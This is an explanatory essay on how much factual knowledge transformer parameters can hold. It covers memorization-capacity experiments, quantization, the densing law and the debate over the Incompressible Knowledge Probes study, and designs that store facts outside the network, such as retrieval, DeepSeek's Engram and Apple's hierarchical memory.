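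Two of Song and Ye's training settings probably lowered their result. One was dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals during training. They applied it to 20% of the signals in part of each feed-forward step. The other was weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights toward zero and was at least 50 times as strong as in Allen-Zhu and Li's main runs. Developers use both to discourage memorization. Song and Ye describe their figure as what these models achieved under these conditions, and it isn't evidence that transformers in general can hold only 0.8 bits.

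| Source | Material | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in imaginary biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in imaginary biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 1 million steps | 3.6 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, stored in an adapter | Up to 16,000 steps | At least 2.0 |
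| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 passes, with dropout and strong weight decay | 0.8 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits from the earlier literature. The lower end seems the better guide for facts that a model can use to answer questions.

Even at the higher rate, a model's capacity is tiny compared with the amount of text it is trained on. At 3.6 bits per parameter, V4-Pro could hold 5.8 trillion bits, or about 0.17 bits for each token of its training text. Storing a token chosen at random from its vocabulary would take 17 bits. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text and found that small models memorize passages until the models reach capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorize less of each passage and get better at predicting passages that weren't in their training text. The researchers suggest that a full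 model has to save space by storing what passages have in common.

### Could far fewer parameters be enough?

So far, twice as many facts have required about twice as many parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer can, in principle, memorize the right next token for N different texts with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. Four times as many facts would then need only about twice as many parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a million yes-or-no facts would take 500,000 parameters. The square root of a million is only 1,000, although the theorem leaves out constant and logarithmic factors that would raise the real number.

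Both results can be true because the theorem lets a single parameter hold a very large amount of information. A million random yes-or-no facts have 2^1,000,000 possible sets of answers, and a model needs different parameter values for each set. P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2^(P × b) different settings, so P × b must be at least a million. A model with 1,000 parameters would need at least 1,000 bits in each.

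Developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight. At 16 bits, a million yes-or-no facts need at least 62,500 parameters, and two million need at least 125,000. When the size of a weight is fixed, the minimum number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of facts, not with its square root. Kajitsuka and Sato distinguish the number of parameters from the number of bits needed to store them. Their theorem allows fewer parameters, but the total memory must still be at least as large as the information in the facts.

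The result also requires inputs that are clearly distinct from one another. Without that condition, memorizing N items takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, according to an older theorem. The network in the proof is extremely deep. Its number of layers grows roughly as the square root of N, while Chinchilla has 80 layers. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to expect that training would find them.

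### Where the Purdue models keep their facts

A newer challenge comes from trained models. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of facts perfectly. Each fact linked two entities through a relation, as in "Paris, capital of, France," but with the second entity drawn at random. The researchers used three relations and sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. Their models had a single layer, and each saw every fact up to 40,000 times. To find good training settings, they ran 60 trials for each of two learning schedules.

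Basareh and colleagues measured a model's size by its width, the number of values it keeps for each token. The largest set of facts was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, yet the required width grew only from about 3 to 19. A logarithm fits this growth well, and their statistical tests reject a straight line and a power law. For the largest set, the attention and feed-forward steps had 4,617 weights. They conclude that language models may be able to hold much more knowledge than earlier studies suggest.

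Counting the bits makes this much less surprising. Each of the 49,920 facts picks out one of 16,640 entities, which takes 14 bits, so the set contains about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of the 4,617 weights. Even at 32 bits each, the weights could hold only about 148,000 bits, a fifth of the total, so the model must keep most of the facts somewhere else.

About 99% of the model's weights are in the embedding table, which contains the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the network. In this experiment every entity is its own token, so the table has a row of 19 trained weights for each of the 16,640 entities. Together with the rows for the three relations, this comes to about 316,000 weights. Basareh and colleagues calculate that the model stores 2.18 bits per parameter when the table is included. For their six largest sets the figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19, and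 it seems to be leveling off.

A constant storage rate would by itself make the table's width grow with the logarithm of the number of entities. Each new entity adds three facts, worth about 42 bits in the largest set, and one row to the table. At 2 bits per weight, the row needs about 21 weights, close to the 19 that Basareh and colleagues found. With more entities to choose from, specifying the right answer takes more bits, and because that number grows logarithmically, so does the width of the rows.

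Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which shrank the table from 9,217 rows to 192. The required width rose from 6 to 45, and the number of weights outside the table rose from about 500 to 25,000. From these widths, we calculate that the whole model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. With the smaller table, the model kept its facts in the rest of the network and used a similar number of parameters per bit.

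Adding layers gives a similar result. At a width of 8, a model with one layer learned 730 facts and a model with 16 layers learned 4,850. At every depth tested, the models stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter, counting all parameters.

Two bits per parameter may not be a fixed limit for all transformers. Basareh and colleagues found that OLMo-3, a newer transformer design, could store 6,240 facts with a width of 6, compared with 14 for GPT-2. That would be about 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses the same table for reading and writing tokens, or about 2.7 if it has a separate table for each. Allen-Zhu and Li found no such advantage for the newer designs they tested, Llama and Mistral, so the experiment is worth repeating on larger sets of facts.

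Basareh and colleagues also show that poorly tuned training can make a model's capacity look smaller than it is. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the required width grew much faster. But their well-tuned models saw each fact up to 40 times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li's and still stored about 2 bits per parameter. Earlier studies therefore probably did not miss a lot of capacity by stopping training too soon. The result also suggests that the kind of material explains more of Morris and colleagues' higher figure than the length of training does.

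Large language models can't add a row to their embedding table for every new person or company. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary stays the same size however many facts it learns, and most names take several tokens. Basareh and colleagues point out that the Purdue experiments don't test how width must grow when the size of the table is fixed.

### Storing the same fact twice

All these rates are for independent facts. Many real facts follow from each other, and a model could save a lot of space by storing one and deriving the others. Ordinary training often fails to achieve this. A model may learn that a company's legal representative is Zhang but fail to identify which company Zhang represents, a problem researchers call the reversal curse.

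Developers can train a model on the fact in both directions. Lu and colleagues tested whether it then stores the fact once or twice. They trained one set of models on facts about a group of companies in both directions, and another set on forward facts about one group and reversed facts about a different group. If a model could store a fact once and read it either way, the first set should have retained more. Both sets retained about the same share of the facts, which suggests that the models stored a fact and its reverse separately.

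The result was the same for facts that take two steps to derive. A model that has stored the longitudes of two companies could calculate the difference between them instead of storing it separately, but models that learned both the longitudes and the differences saved no space. The models did save space when two facts about the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for its type, where the same input leads to both answers.

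In the Purdue experiments, Basareh and colleagues built one set of facts from symmetric relations, such as "sibling of," where every fact also appears in reverse. In another set, a third of the facts followed from two others, as a mother's parent is a grandparent. From 360 facts upward, both sets fit in narrower models than the same number of independent facts. So a transformer can store related facts together, but this happened only with the full search for training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and the number of examples per step, related facts took as much room as unrelated ones, as Lu and colleagues had found.

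Lu and colleagues' task may also have been harder. In the Purdue experiment, an entity has the same token and the same row of the table whether it appears in the question or the answer, and a symmetric relation is the same in both directions. Lu and colleagues' models had to produce a company's full name, over several tokens, from a registration number, which is closer to what a chatbot has to do.

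The possible saving depends on how much of what models store is redundant. Perfect sharing would roughly halve the space for facts that a model now stores separately in each direction, and save more on facts that follow from many others. It would save no space on an isolated fact, such as a stranger's birthday. Neither study tests whether a model can answer a reversed question when its training text gave the fact in only one direction.

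### Using fewer bits for each weight

If a model stores only 2 bits of facts in each weight, 16 bits per weight seems like more than it needs. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16. Quantization rounds weights to one of these smaller sets of values. The model keeps the same number of parameters but needs less memory, and the chips move less data for each token.

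At the present laboratory rate of two bits per weight, facts take up one eighth of a 16-bit weight, one quarter of an 8-bit weight and half of a 4-bit weight. No training method can store more than 8 bits of random facts in an 8-bit weight, so knowledge per weight could rise at most fourfold at that precision. A real model would gain less, because its weights are also needed for retrieving facts and processing language.

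Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much of this unused space developers can remove. They trained models with 16-bit weights, then rounded the weights to fewer bits. At 8 bits, the models lost almost no knowledge, even when filled to capacity. At 4 bits, they kept only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

A model full of facts therefore took more memory to hold the same knowledge at 4 bits per parameter than at 8. If each parameter holds 2 bits of knowledge, storing a trillion bits takes 500 billion parameters, which occupy 1,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 500 gigabytes at 8. At 4 bits, each parameter holds only 0.7 bits of knowledge, so the same trillion bits would take about 1.4 trillion parameters and just over 700 gigabytes. A model with plenty of unused capacity might lose less knowledge when rounded to 4 bits, since its parameters wouldn't have to be as precise.

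Raising the precision of the weights adds little storage. Morris and colleagues trained the same models with 16-bit and 32-bit weights, and doubling the memory raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They also mention older research on the perceptron, a single-layer network that can hold at most about 2 bits per parameter. The main limits on storage seem to be how a network uses its weights and how training sets them, because the weights have many more digits than the facts require.

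Tests of general ability can miss a loss of factual knowledge. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have compressed models to fewer than 2 bits per weight and kept much of their usefulness. Even if such a model writes and reasons well, it can't hold 2 bits of random facts in each weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be quantized during training, so that the network can adapt to the coarser values. They rounded the weights only after training, so their experiments don't show how many facts such a model would hold. If it still stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight, it would need half as much memory as an 8-bit model with the same knowledge.

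## Do newer models do more with each parameter?

The experiments on storage used small models that researchers trained for the purpose. To find out whether developers are getting more out of each parameter, we have to compare the models they have released over several years, as two studies did. In one, the best open models doubled their capability per parameter about every three and a half months. In the other, the number of obscure facts that models of the same size could recall hardly rose between 2023 and 2026. Both results can be right because the studies tested different abilities.

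### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called capability density. It is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's scores, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

The reference model is a pair of fitted curves. Xiao and colleagues trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the training text of their team's MiniCPM-3-4B, and used them to fit a scaling law that predicts the loss on correct test answers from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so the researchers used larger MiniCPM models to fit a second curve, from loss to test score. Together, the two curves predict what a reference model of any size would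 score after training on a trillion tokens. Running the calculation backwards gives the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach a given score.

Xiao and colleagues rated 29 open models, all before any fine-tuning for chat, using scores from five benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

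The researchers then fitted an exponential curve to the highest density at each date. The natural logarithm of density rose by about 0.007 a day, and since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, density doubled roughly every 99 days, or 3.3 months. A later version, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025, covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

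At 3.5 months per doubling, density rises tenfold in just under a year. A new model with 7 billion parameters should match a year-old model with 70 billion, provided the older one was among the densest of its time. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, an early example, did slightly better than this trend. Released in February 2024, it scored about as well as Mistral-7B from the previous September, with 35% of the parameters.

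Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold for a considerable time, but it can't hold forever. After four more years at this rate, a model with about 5 million parameters, small enough to fit in 10 megabytes, would match a current model with 70 billion.

### How far can we trust the doubling time?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion, so any benefit from extra training counts as higher density. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using more training computation, as it does whenever developers train a small model far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Users still get a smaller model that does the same work, but we can't tell from the law whether training has become more efficient.

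Some of the improvement may not be real. Test questions, or exercises very like them, can end up in the training text, which researchers call contamination. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that some developers have over-optimized their models for benchmarks. Constant contamination would have raised all the scores without creating a trend, but contamination has probably increased as training sets have grown and developers have added more artificially generated text. Converting scores to parameters can also magnify small errors. Near the top of a test, even a much larger reference model scores only slightly higher, so a score inflated by one or two points can look like the result of many more parameters.

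Another objection is that small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Google distilled Gemma-2-9B, one of the two densest models in the 2024 study, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its high density is useful to anyone who runs it, but Google had to train the larger model first. Distillation also doesn't reliably raise density. When Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their larger originals, only Gemma-2-9B was denser.

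The results also depend on the choice of reference models. If these had needed twice as many parameters for every score, all the densities would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But if their scores had risen more slowly or more quickly with size, the growth rate would change. We can't easily check how their scores rise with size, because their scaling law was extrapolated from models with less than a billion parameters. The growth rate also depends on the choice of tests and dates. On MMLU alone, density doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days afterwards.

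These objections cast doubt on the exact doubling time, but probably not on the direction of the trend. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, found large gains at fixed size without using a reference model. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, he collected the scores that developers had published for open models and estimated how much they changed each month among models of the same size. Scores rose by 0.58 percentage points a month on MMLU and by 1.99 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Contamination could have inflated these gains as well, since developers reported the scores themselves.

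### A test of obscure facts

Li was mainly interested in facts. He distinguishes procedural capability, which is skill at doing things with information, from factual capacity, which is how many facts a model can hold that it couldn't work out from others. Better training can fit more procedural capability into the same weights, because a model that learns a general method for long division no longer needs to store separate answers. But a model can't use a general method to work out the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, so it has to store that fact.

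Li assembled 1,400 questions to measure factual knowledge alone, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth includes one about Eliot, and the seventh includes one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. For the hard ones, Li used Wikidata and records of computer scientists, because a language model can't write reliable questions about facts it hasn't learned.

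He assigned the tiers using six "landmark" models, ranging in size from a half-billion-parameter model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He put a question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or in the seventh tier if none did. If a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one didn't, he dropped the question.

Li then tested 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. On his fitted line, a model with 10 billion parameters scores 40%, one with 100 billion scores 56%, and one with a trillion scores 72%. The line accounts for 91% of the variance in scores.

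Models gained little from writing out their reasoning before they answered. Across 30 models that can run with or without this step, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average and made no difference on the most obscure tier. Li concludes that written reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact but can't supply one the model never stored.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters do. Among the 41 such models in the sample, total size accounts for 67% of the variation in scores and active size for 41%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It scored 69%, which matches the line's prediction for 671 billion parameters, while the prediction for 37 billion is 49%.

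### Did newer models know more?

Li jointly estimated the effects of size and release date on the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.33, so the data are consistent with no change.

If the densing law applied to these facts, the rise would be ten times as large. In this sample, doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 points. Doubling density every 3.5 months should have the same effect, so the rise would be about 1.29 points a month.

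The densing law implies that facts per parameter should have increased about 600-fold over the 32 months of releases. Li's best estimate corresponds to slightly less than a doubling, and the top of his range to roughly a fivefold increase. So the data rule out anything close to the densing law, but not slow progress.

The table compares this result with Li's estimates for other tests. A point doesn't represent the same improvement on every test, so the contrast between the factual tests and the others matters more than the exact figures.

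| Test | What it mostly measures | Open models | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Obscure facts | 100 | +0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge and reasoning | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | +1.99 points |

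Developers have evidently learned to fit more skill into each parameter, but they apparently haven't learned to fit in a larger number of obscure facts, or have done so far more slowly.

### A critique and a revision

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention because Li also used his line in reverse, to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. He put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and published their objections on the forum LessWrong as *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026).

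The most serious problem was in the scoring. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score on a tier. He wrote that he had left such scores as they were, but his code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. It raised the average score of models with under a billion parameters from −0.39 to about 0.05, and that of the largest models only from 0.51 to 0.57. The line was therefore too flat, which made a high score like GPT-5.5's correspond to a much larger model than it would have without the floor at zero.

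Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions, about 9% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. One asks where Cape Simpson is and accepts only Greenland as the answer, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't believe this number either, and take the size of the change as a sign that the method can't yet reliably estimate how large closed models are.

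Li's revised paper no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so scores can't go below zero and the floor on scores makes no difference. Li also removed 89 faulty questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, which is too wide to be of much use.

The trend stayed flat after these changes. Scores at a fixed size fell by 0.10 points a month in the first version and rose by 0.13 in the revised version, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence retested the first version with and without the floor. They also adjusted for differences between developers and between model families, and tried leaving out the landmark models. The change never exceeded 0.4 points a month in either direction, while the densing law predicted a rise of 1.17. However, they object to Li's claim to have "falsified" the law, because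 Xiao and colleagues didn't intend it to cover the recall of facts.

Benjamin and Lawrence also accept the result on mixture-of-experts models, though they note that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that makes active size look like a worse predictor than it is. But other comparisons confirmed that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters knows about as much as a dense model of that size.

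Their work reused Li's questions and data, so it isn't an independent replication. SimpleQA is closer to an independent check, because OpenAI wrote the questions and each developer tested its own models. Its trend is also flat, but it covers only ten models.

### What else could explain the flat trend?

Newer models may know more than their answers show. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, compared with 73% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and its predecessor only 15%. Li thinks most of the gap comes from refusals. Claude models aren't among the 100 in the trend, but if open models have also become more cautious, their scores would understate their progress. The first version of the study penalized wrong guesses, which favored cautious models, yet its trend was also flat. That is somewhat reassuring,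 but a model that declines a question it could have answered loses credit under either rule.

The choice of questions is harder to assess. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. Size matters least on these questions, so removing them makes the link between size and knowledge look stronger than it is, and might also hide progress in small models. Leaving the landmarks out of the analysis, as Benjamin and Lawrence did, doesn't restore the missing questions. The hard tiers also cover a narrow range of subjects. About 43% of the questions in the top three tiers are about computer scientists.

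The two studies also follow different groups of models. Xiao and colleagues tracked the densest model at each date, while Li's trend describes the average model, so it could miss progress among the densest models. Some results suggest such progress. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B scored 61%, while the older Qwen3-235B, with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 55%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did as well as Li's trend predicts for a model 5.4 times its size.

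But individual scores can be misleading. Without written reasoning, V4-Flash scored 75% and the much larger V4-Pro only 60%, even though V4-Pro did far better on DeepSeek's own test of obscure facts. Even if the 5.4-fold figure is right, it is far smaller than the 600-fold increase the densing law would imply.

Li's explanation is that facts can't be compressed, however much training improves. That is true of independent facts, but it limits a model only once its weights are nearly full, and released models seem to have plenty of room. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that 7 billion parameters can hold the facts in the English Wikipedia. Yet Llama 3 8B scored only 36% on the fourth tier and 12% on the fifth, where many of the questions concern places and institutions with Wikipedia pages. Its weights also have to hold language and skills, but lack of space seems unlikely to explain so many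 missing facts.

More likely, the model didn't see these facts often enough. Li's results on well-known institutions and landmarks support this. Models identified them by name 73% of the time but gave the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

If exposure is the main limit, the flat trend may partly reflect developers' choice of training text. Adding code, mathematics and worked exercises would raise scores on reasoning tests without teaching a model about places like Eliot, Maine. Neither study measured how the mix of training text changed, so we can't tell how much this contributed to the flat trend.

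Allen-Zhu and Li controlled how often each model saw each fact and found no higher storage limit in the newer designs they tested. Different training text might still bring released models closer to that limit.

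## Can factual knowledge be stored outside the network that reasons?

Developers have learned to fit more skill into each parameter, but the number of obscure facts each parameter can hold has hardly increased. That suggests keeping the skill in the network and storing the facts outside it. Several designs do this, and some let a small network answer factual questions as well as a network more than twice its size. The facts take up at least as much space as before, but most of them can be kept in slower, cheaper memory and add little computation per token.

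### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls the small network that would remain a "cognitive core." According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he described it in a June 27, 2025 post as a model with a few billion parameters that would run all the time on every personal computer. The essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* had made much the same prediction a few weeks earlier. Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* quotes a bolder version from Karpathy, who expects people to have productive conversations with a billion-parameter model in 20 years. The model would have to look up many facts, but "it knows that it doesn't know" them.

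Karpathy thinks present training is wasteful because it rewards models for memorizing the internet. Models can even recite the hashes of common numbers, which are long strings of characters that almost nobody needs. He also thinks all this memory hinders them. In an October 2025 interview, he told Patel that he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight chips in nanochat, a small chatbot program. The coding models he was using kept trying to replace it with the standard routine, which is far more common in their training text.

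Trivia is hard to leave out of training text because people's writing mixes good thinking with the facts they were thinking about. Karpathy expects large models to rewrite the text into a better form for training small ones, which is why he said in 2024 that models have to get larger before they can get smaller.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke finds the idea attractive. He sees no reason for a model to use the weights that store the order of the kings of England when you ask it which email in your inbox matters most. (A mixture-of-experts model already skips much of this computation.) But he doubts that the most useful models will ever be reasoners with almost no general knowledge.

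He objects that skills may depend on known examples. People learn a technique from particular cases before applying it more widely, so removing the cases from a model might also remove the technique. He adds that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, which may not fit in a small model. He cites research at Anthropic in which a small model had a pattern of activity for "dog," while a larger one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet." He also expects people to keep choosing larger models as long as those are noticeably smarter. Phones can already run models stronger than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but he considers these models mostly toys.

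The last objection is about demand and could be right even if a good core is possible. The other two imply that removing facts from a model will weaken its reasoning. DeepSeek's two V4 models are mild evidence against this, since V4-Flash reasons nearly as well as V4-Pro and knows much less. But V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about what can fit in one billion parameters.

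### Looking facts up in documents

Retrieval is the oldest way to supply a model with facts it lacks. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and uses a small network to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar topics get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt. The model then takes the answer from those passages instead of from its own weights.

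Retrieval avoids the problem of exposure, since a search system needs only one copy of a fact. The operator can also correct that copy without retraining anything. Storing a fact as text doesn't necessarily take more space than storing it in weights. Lu and colleagues estimate that a Wikidata fact needs about 67 parameters, or 134 bytes at 16 bits each. A 20-token sentence takes fewer than 100 bytes, though most web pages contain a lot besides useful facts.

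Retrieval gives the model more text to read, which takes extra computation on every question. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple measured this in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), using small models that had not been trained as chatbots. Retrieving passages from the models' own training text, a web collection called DCLM, required 70 terabytes of storage and 2.3 times as much computation per question, and it didn't improve their scores. Retrieval from Wikipedia needed only 21 gigabytes and 1.7 times the computation. It raised a 410-million-parameter model's score on knowledge-heavy tests from 38.5% to 41.6%, but slightly lowered its score on tests that depend more on reading and common sense.

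Larger models can also do worse with retrieved text. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models five passages for each question in biology, law and finance. The passages raised Qwen3-14B's score in law from 35.5 to 44.4 but lowered its score in finance from 44.3 to 42.8. OLMo-2-7B lost more than seven points in finance. These models lacked chat training, and a current assistant can search several times and ignore a useless page, so the tests probably understate what retrieval can do.

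A harder problem is getting a model to search when it needs to. A question about the founding of Eliot, Maine, contains the words needed to find the answer. But if an AI model assisting a doctor hasn't stored a rare drug interaction, nothing may prompt it to search for that interaction. Karpathy's core would need enough general knowledge to recognize when a relevant fact might exist, so it is hard to say how much knowledge developers could safely remove.

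### A lookup table inside the network

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University have built a form of lookup into the transformer itself (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). They argue that ordinary models waste layers recognizing familiar phrases. They cite an experiment in which a model needed six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular woman. In the first two layers, the representation of the last token still meant the country of Wales.

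Their design, Engram, replaces some of this work with a large table:

1. The software treats tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the latest two tokens and the latest three. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each short sequence into a row number. There are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row, so some have to share. Engram therefore uses eight formulas for each length, each with its own table, since two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely do so in all eight.
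3. The software joins the rows it finds into one list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers just as it adjusts the other weights.
4. The network compares the fetched list with its current representation of the token, which already reflects earlier text, and calculates a "gate" between 0 and 1. It multiplies the fetched numbers by the gate and adds them to the representation. If a row doesn't fit the context, the gate can stay nearly closed.

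In the trained model, the gate opened widest at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way."

Cheng and colleagues then tested how much of a model should be a table by moving some of the inactive parameters from experts to the table, while keeping the numbers of total and active parameters fixed. The loss was lowest when the table had 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711, a drop of less than 1%. A model with about 60% in the table still did as well as one with only experts, but beyond that the loss rose. A table can't do calculations that depend on the rest of the text.

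For the main test, they trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Each had 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 72 experts per layer. The other had 55 experts per layer and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion parameters, for a total of 39.5 billion.

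| Test | What it mostly measures | Experts only, 26.7 billion | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge and reasoning | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
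| HumanEval | Short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, the memory helped reasoning more than factual recall, and on PopQA it made almost no difference. This fits the experiments on storage, since parameters moved from experts to a table can hold roughly as many facts as before. Recall on PopQA improved only when the researchers added 12.8 billion parameters. They think the largest model needed more training. That might explain why it scored slightly lower than the smaller Engram model on MATH and HumanEval, although it did better on several other math and programming tests.

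The gain in reasoning probably comes from the layers that no longer have to assemble names and phrases. Cheng and colleagues found that Engram's fifth layer represented names most like about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model, which is the same size. Engram also did better at finding details in long texts. But these results come from single training runs by the design's inventors, and a gain of two or three points on one test could partly be chance.

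When Cheng and colleagues switched off the finished model's table, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. I don't think this follows, because the model had learned to rely on the table to recognize names, and a model that can't identify who a question is about will fail to answer even if the fact is in its other weights. The ordinary model, which has no table, did nearly as well on TriviaQA as the model with one. The result is better evidence that reading a supplied text depends much less on the table, which is encouraging for a core that looks things up.

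### Weights fetched by topic

Pouransari and colleagues at Apple fetch weights for a whole question rather than for each short phrase. They used a small network to sort 3.2 billion web pages into 16 broad topics, then split each topic into 16 narrower ones, and kept splitting until the lowest level had 65,536 topics. Each topic at the levels they use has its own block of weights. For a new question, the software finds the closest topic at each of those levels, fetches the blocks for those topics and attaches them to the model's feed-forward layers.

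In Apple's design, training on a page changes only the main network and the blocks that match that page, so a page about football doesn't change the block for chemical elements. This should protect rare facts. In an ordinary model, every page changes the same weights, and Lu and colleagues found that later facts tend to overwrite earlier ones.

Their smallest model has a main network of 160 million parameters and a bank of 4.6 billion, from which it fetches 18 million at a time. On tests that need specific knowledge, its score rose from 34.1% without the bank to 40.3% with it. An ordinary model with 410 million parameters scored 41.1% after training on the same 2.2 trillion tokens. Part of the small model's gain came from extra training, so the researchers tested it with a fixed block of 18 million parameters in place of the fetched ones. That version scored 35.7%, so most of the gain came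 from fetching the right block.

The memory helped less on a second group of tests, mainly of reading comprehension and common sense. The small model rose from 45.9% to 48.7%, while the 410-million-parameter model scored 53.2%. The claim that the small model matches one more than twice its size therefore holds only for the knowledge tests. Goedecke's worry about size still applies, since the larger network did better on these other tests. Pouransari and colleagues leave ways to improve the small model's reasoning to later work.

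The clearest gains were on rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time, compared with 83% with fetched memory. The facts also seem to be stored in the memory bank, as the design intends. For a 410-million-parameter model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on all the elements from 70% to 20%. A developer might one day be able to delete or replace knowledge about one subject by changing part of the bank.

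### A second model as memory

Wei and colleagues use "memory" to mean a second language model that runs beside the first. They built it in July 2026 from the Pythia models and a text collection of 207 billion tokens. For every position in the text, they searched the whole collection for the most similar contexts and recorded which tokens came next. Then they trained the second model to predict both these results and the actual next token. The finished memory needs no database. Both models read the same text, and the software takes a weighted average of their predictions.

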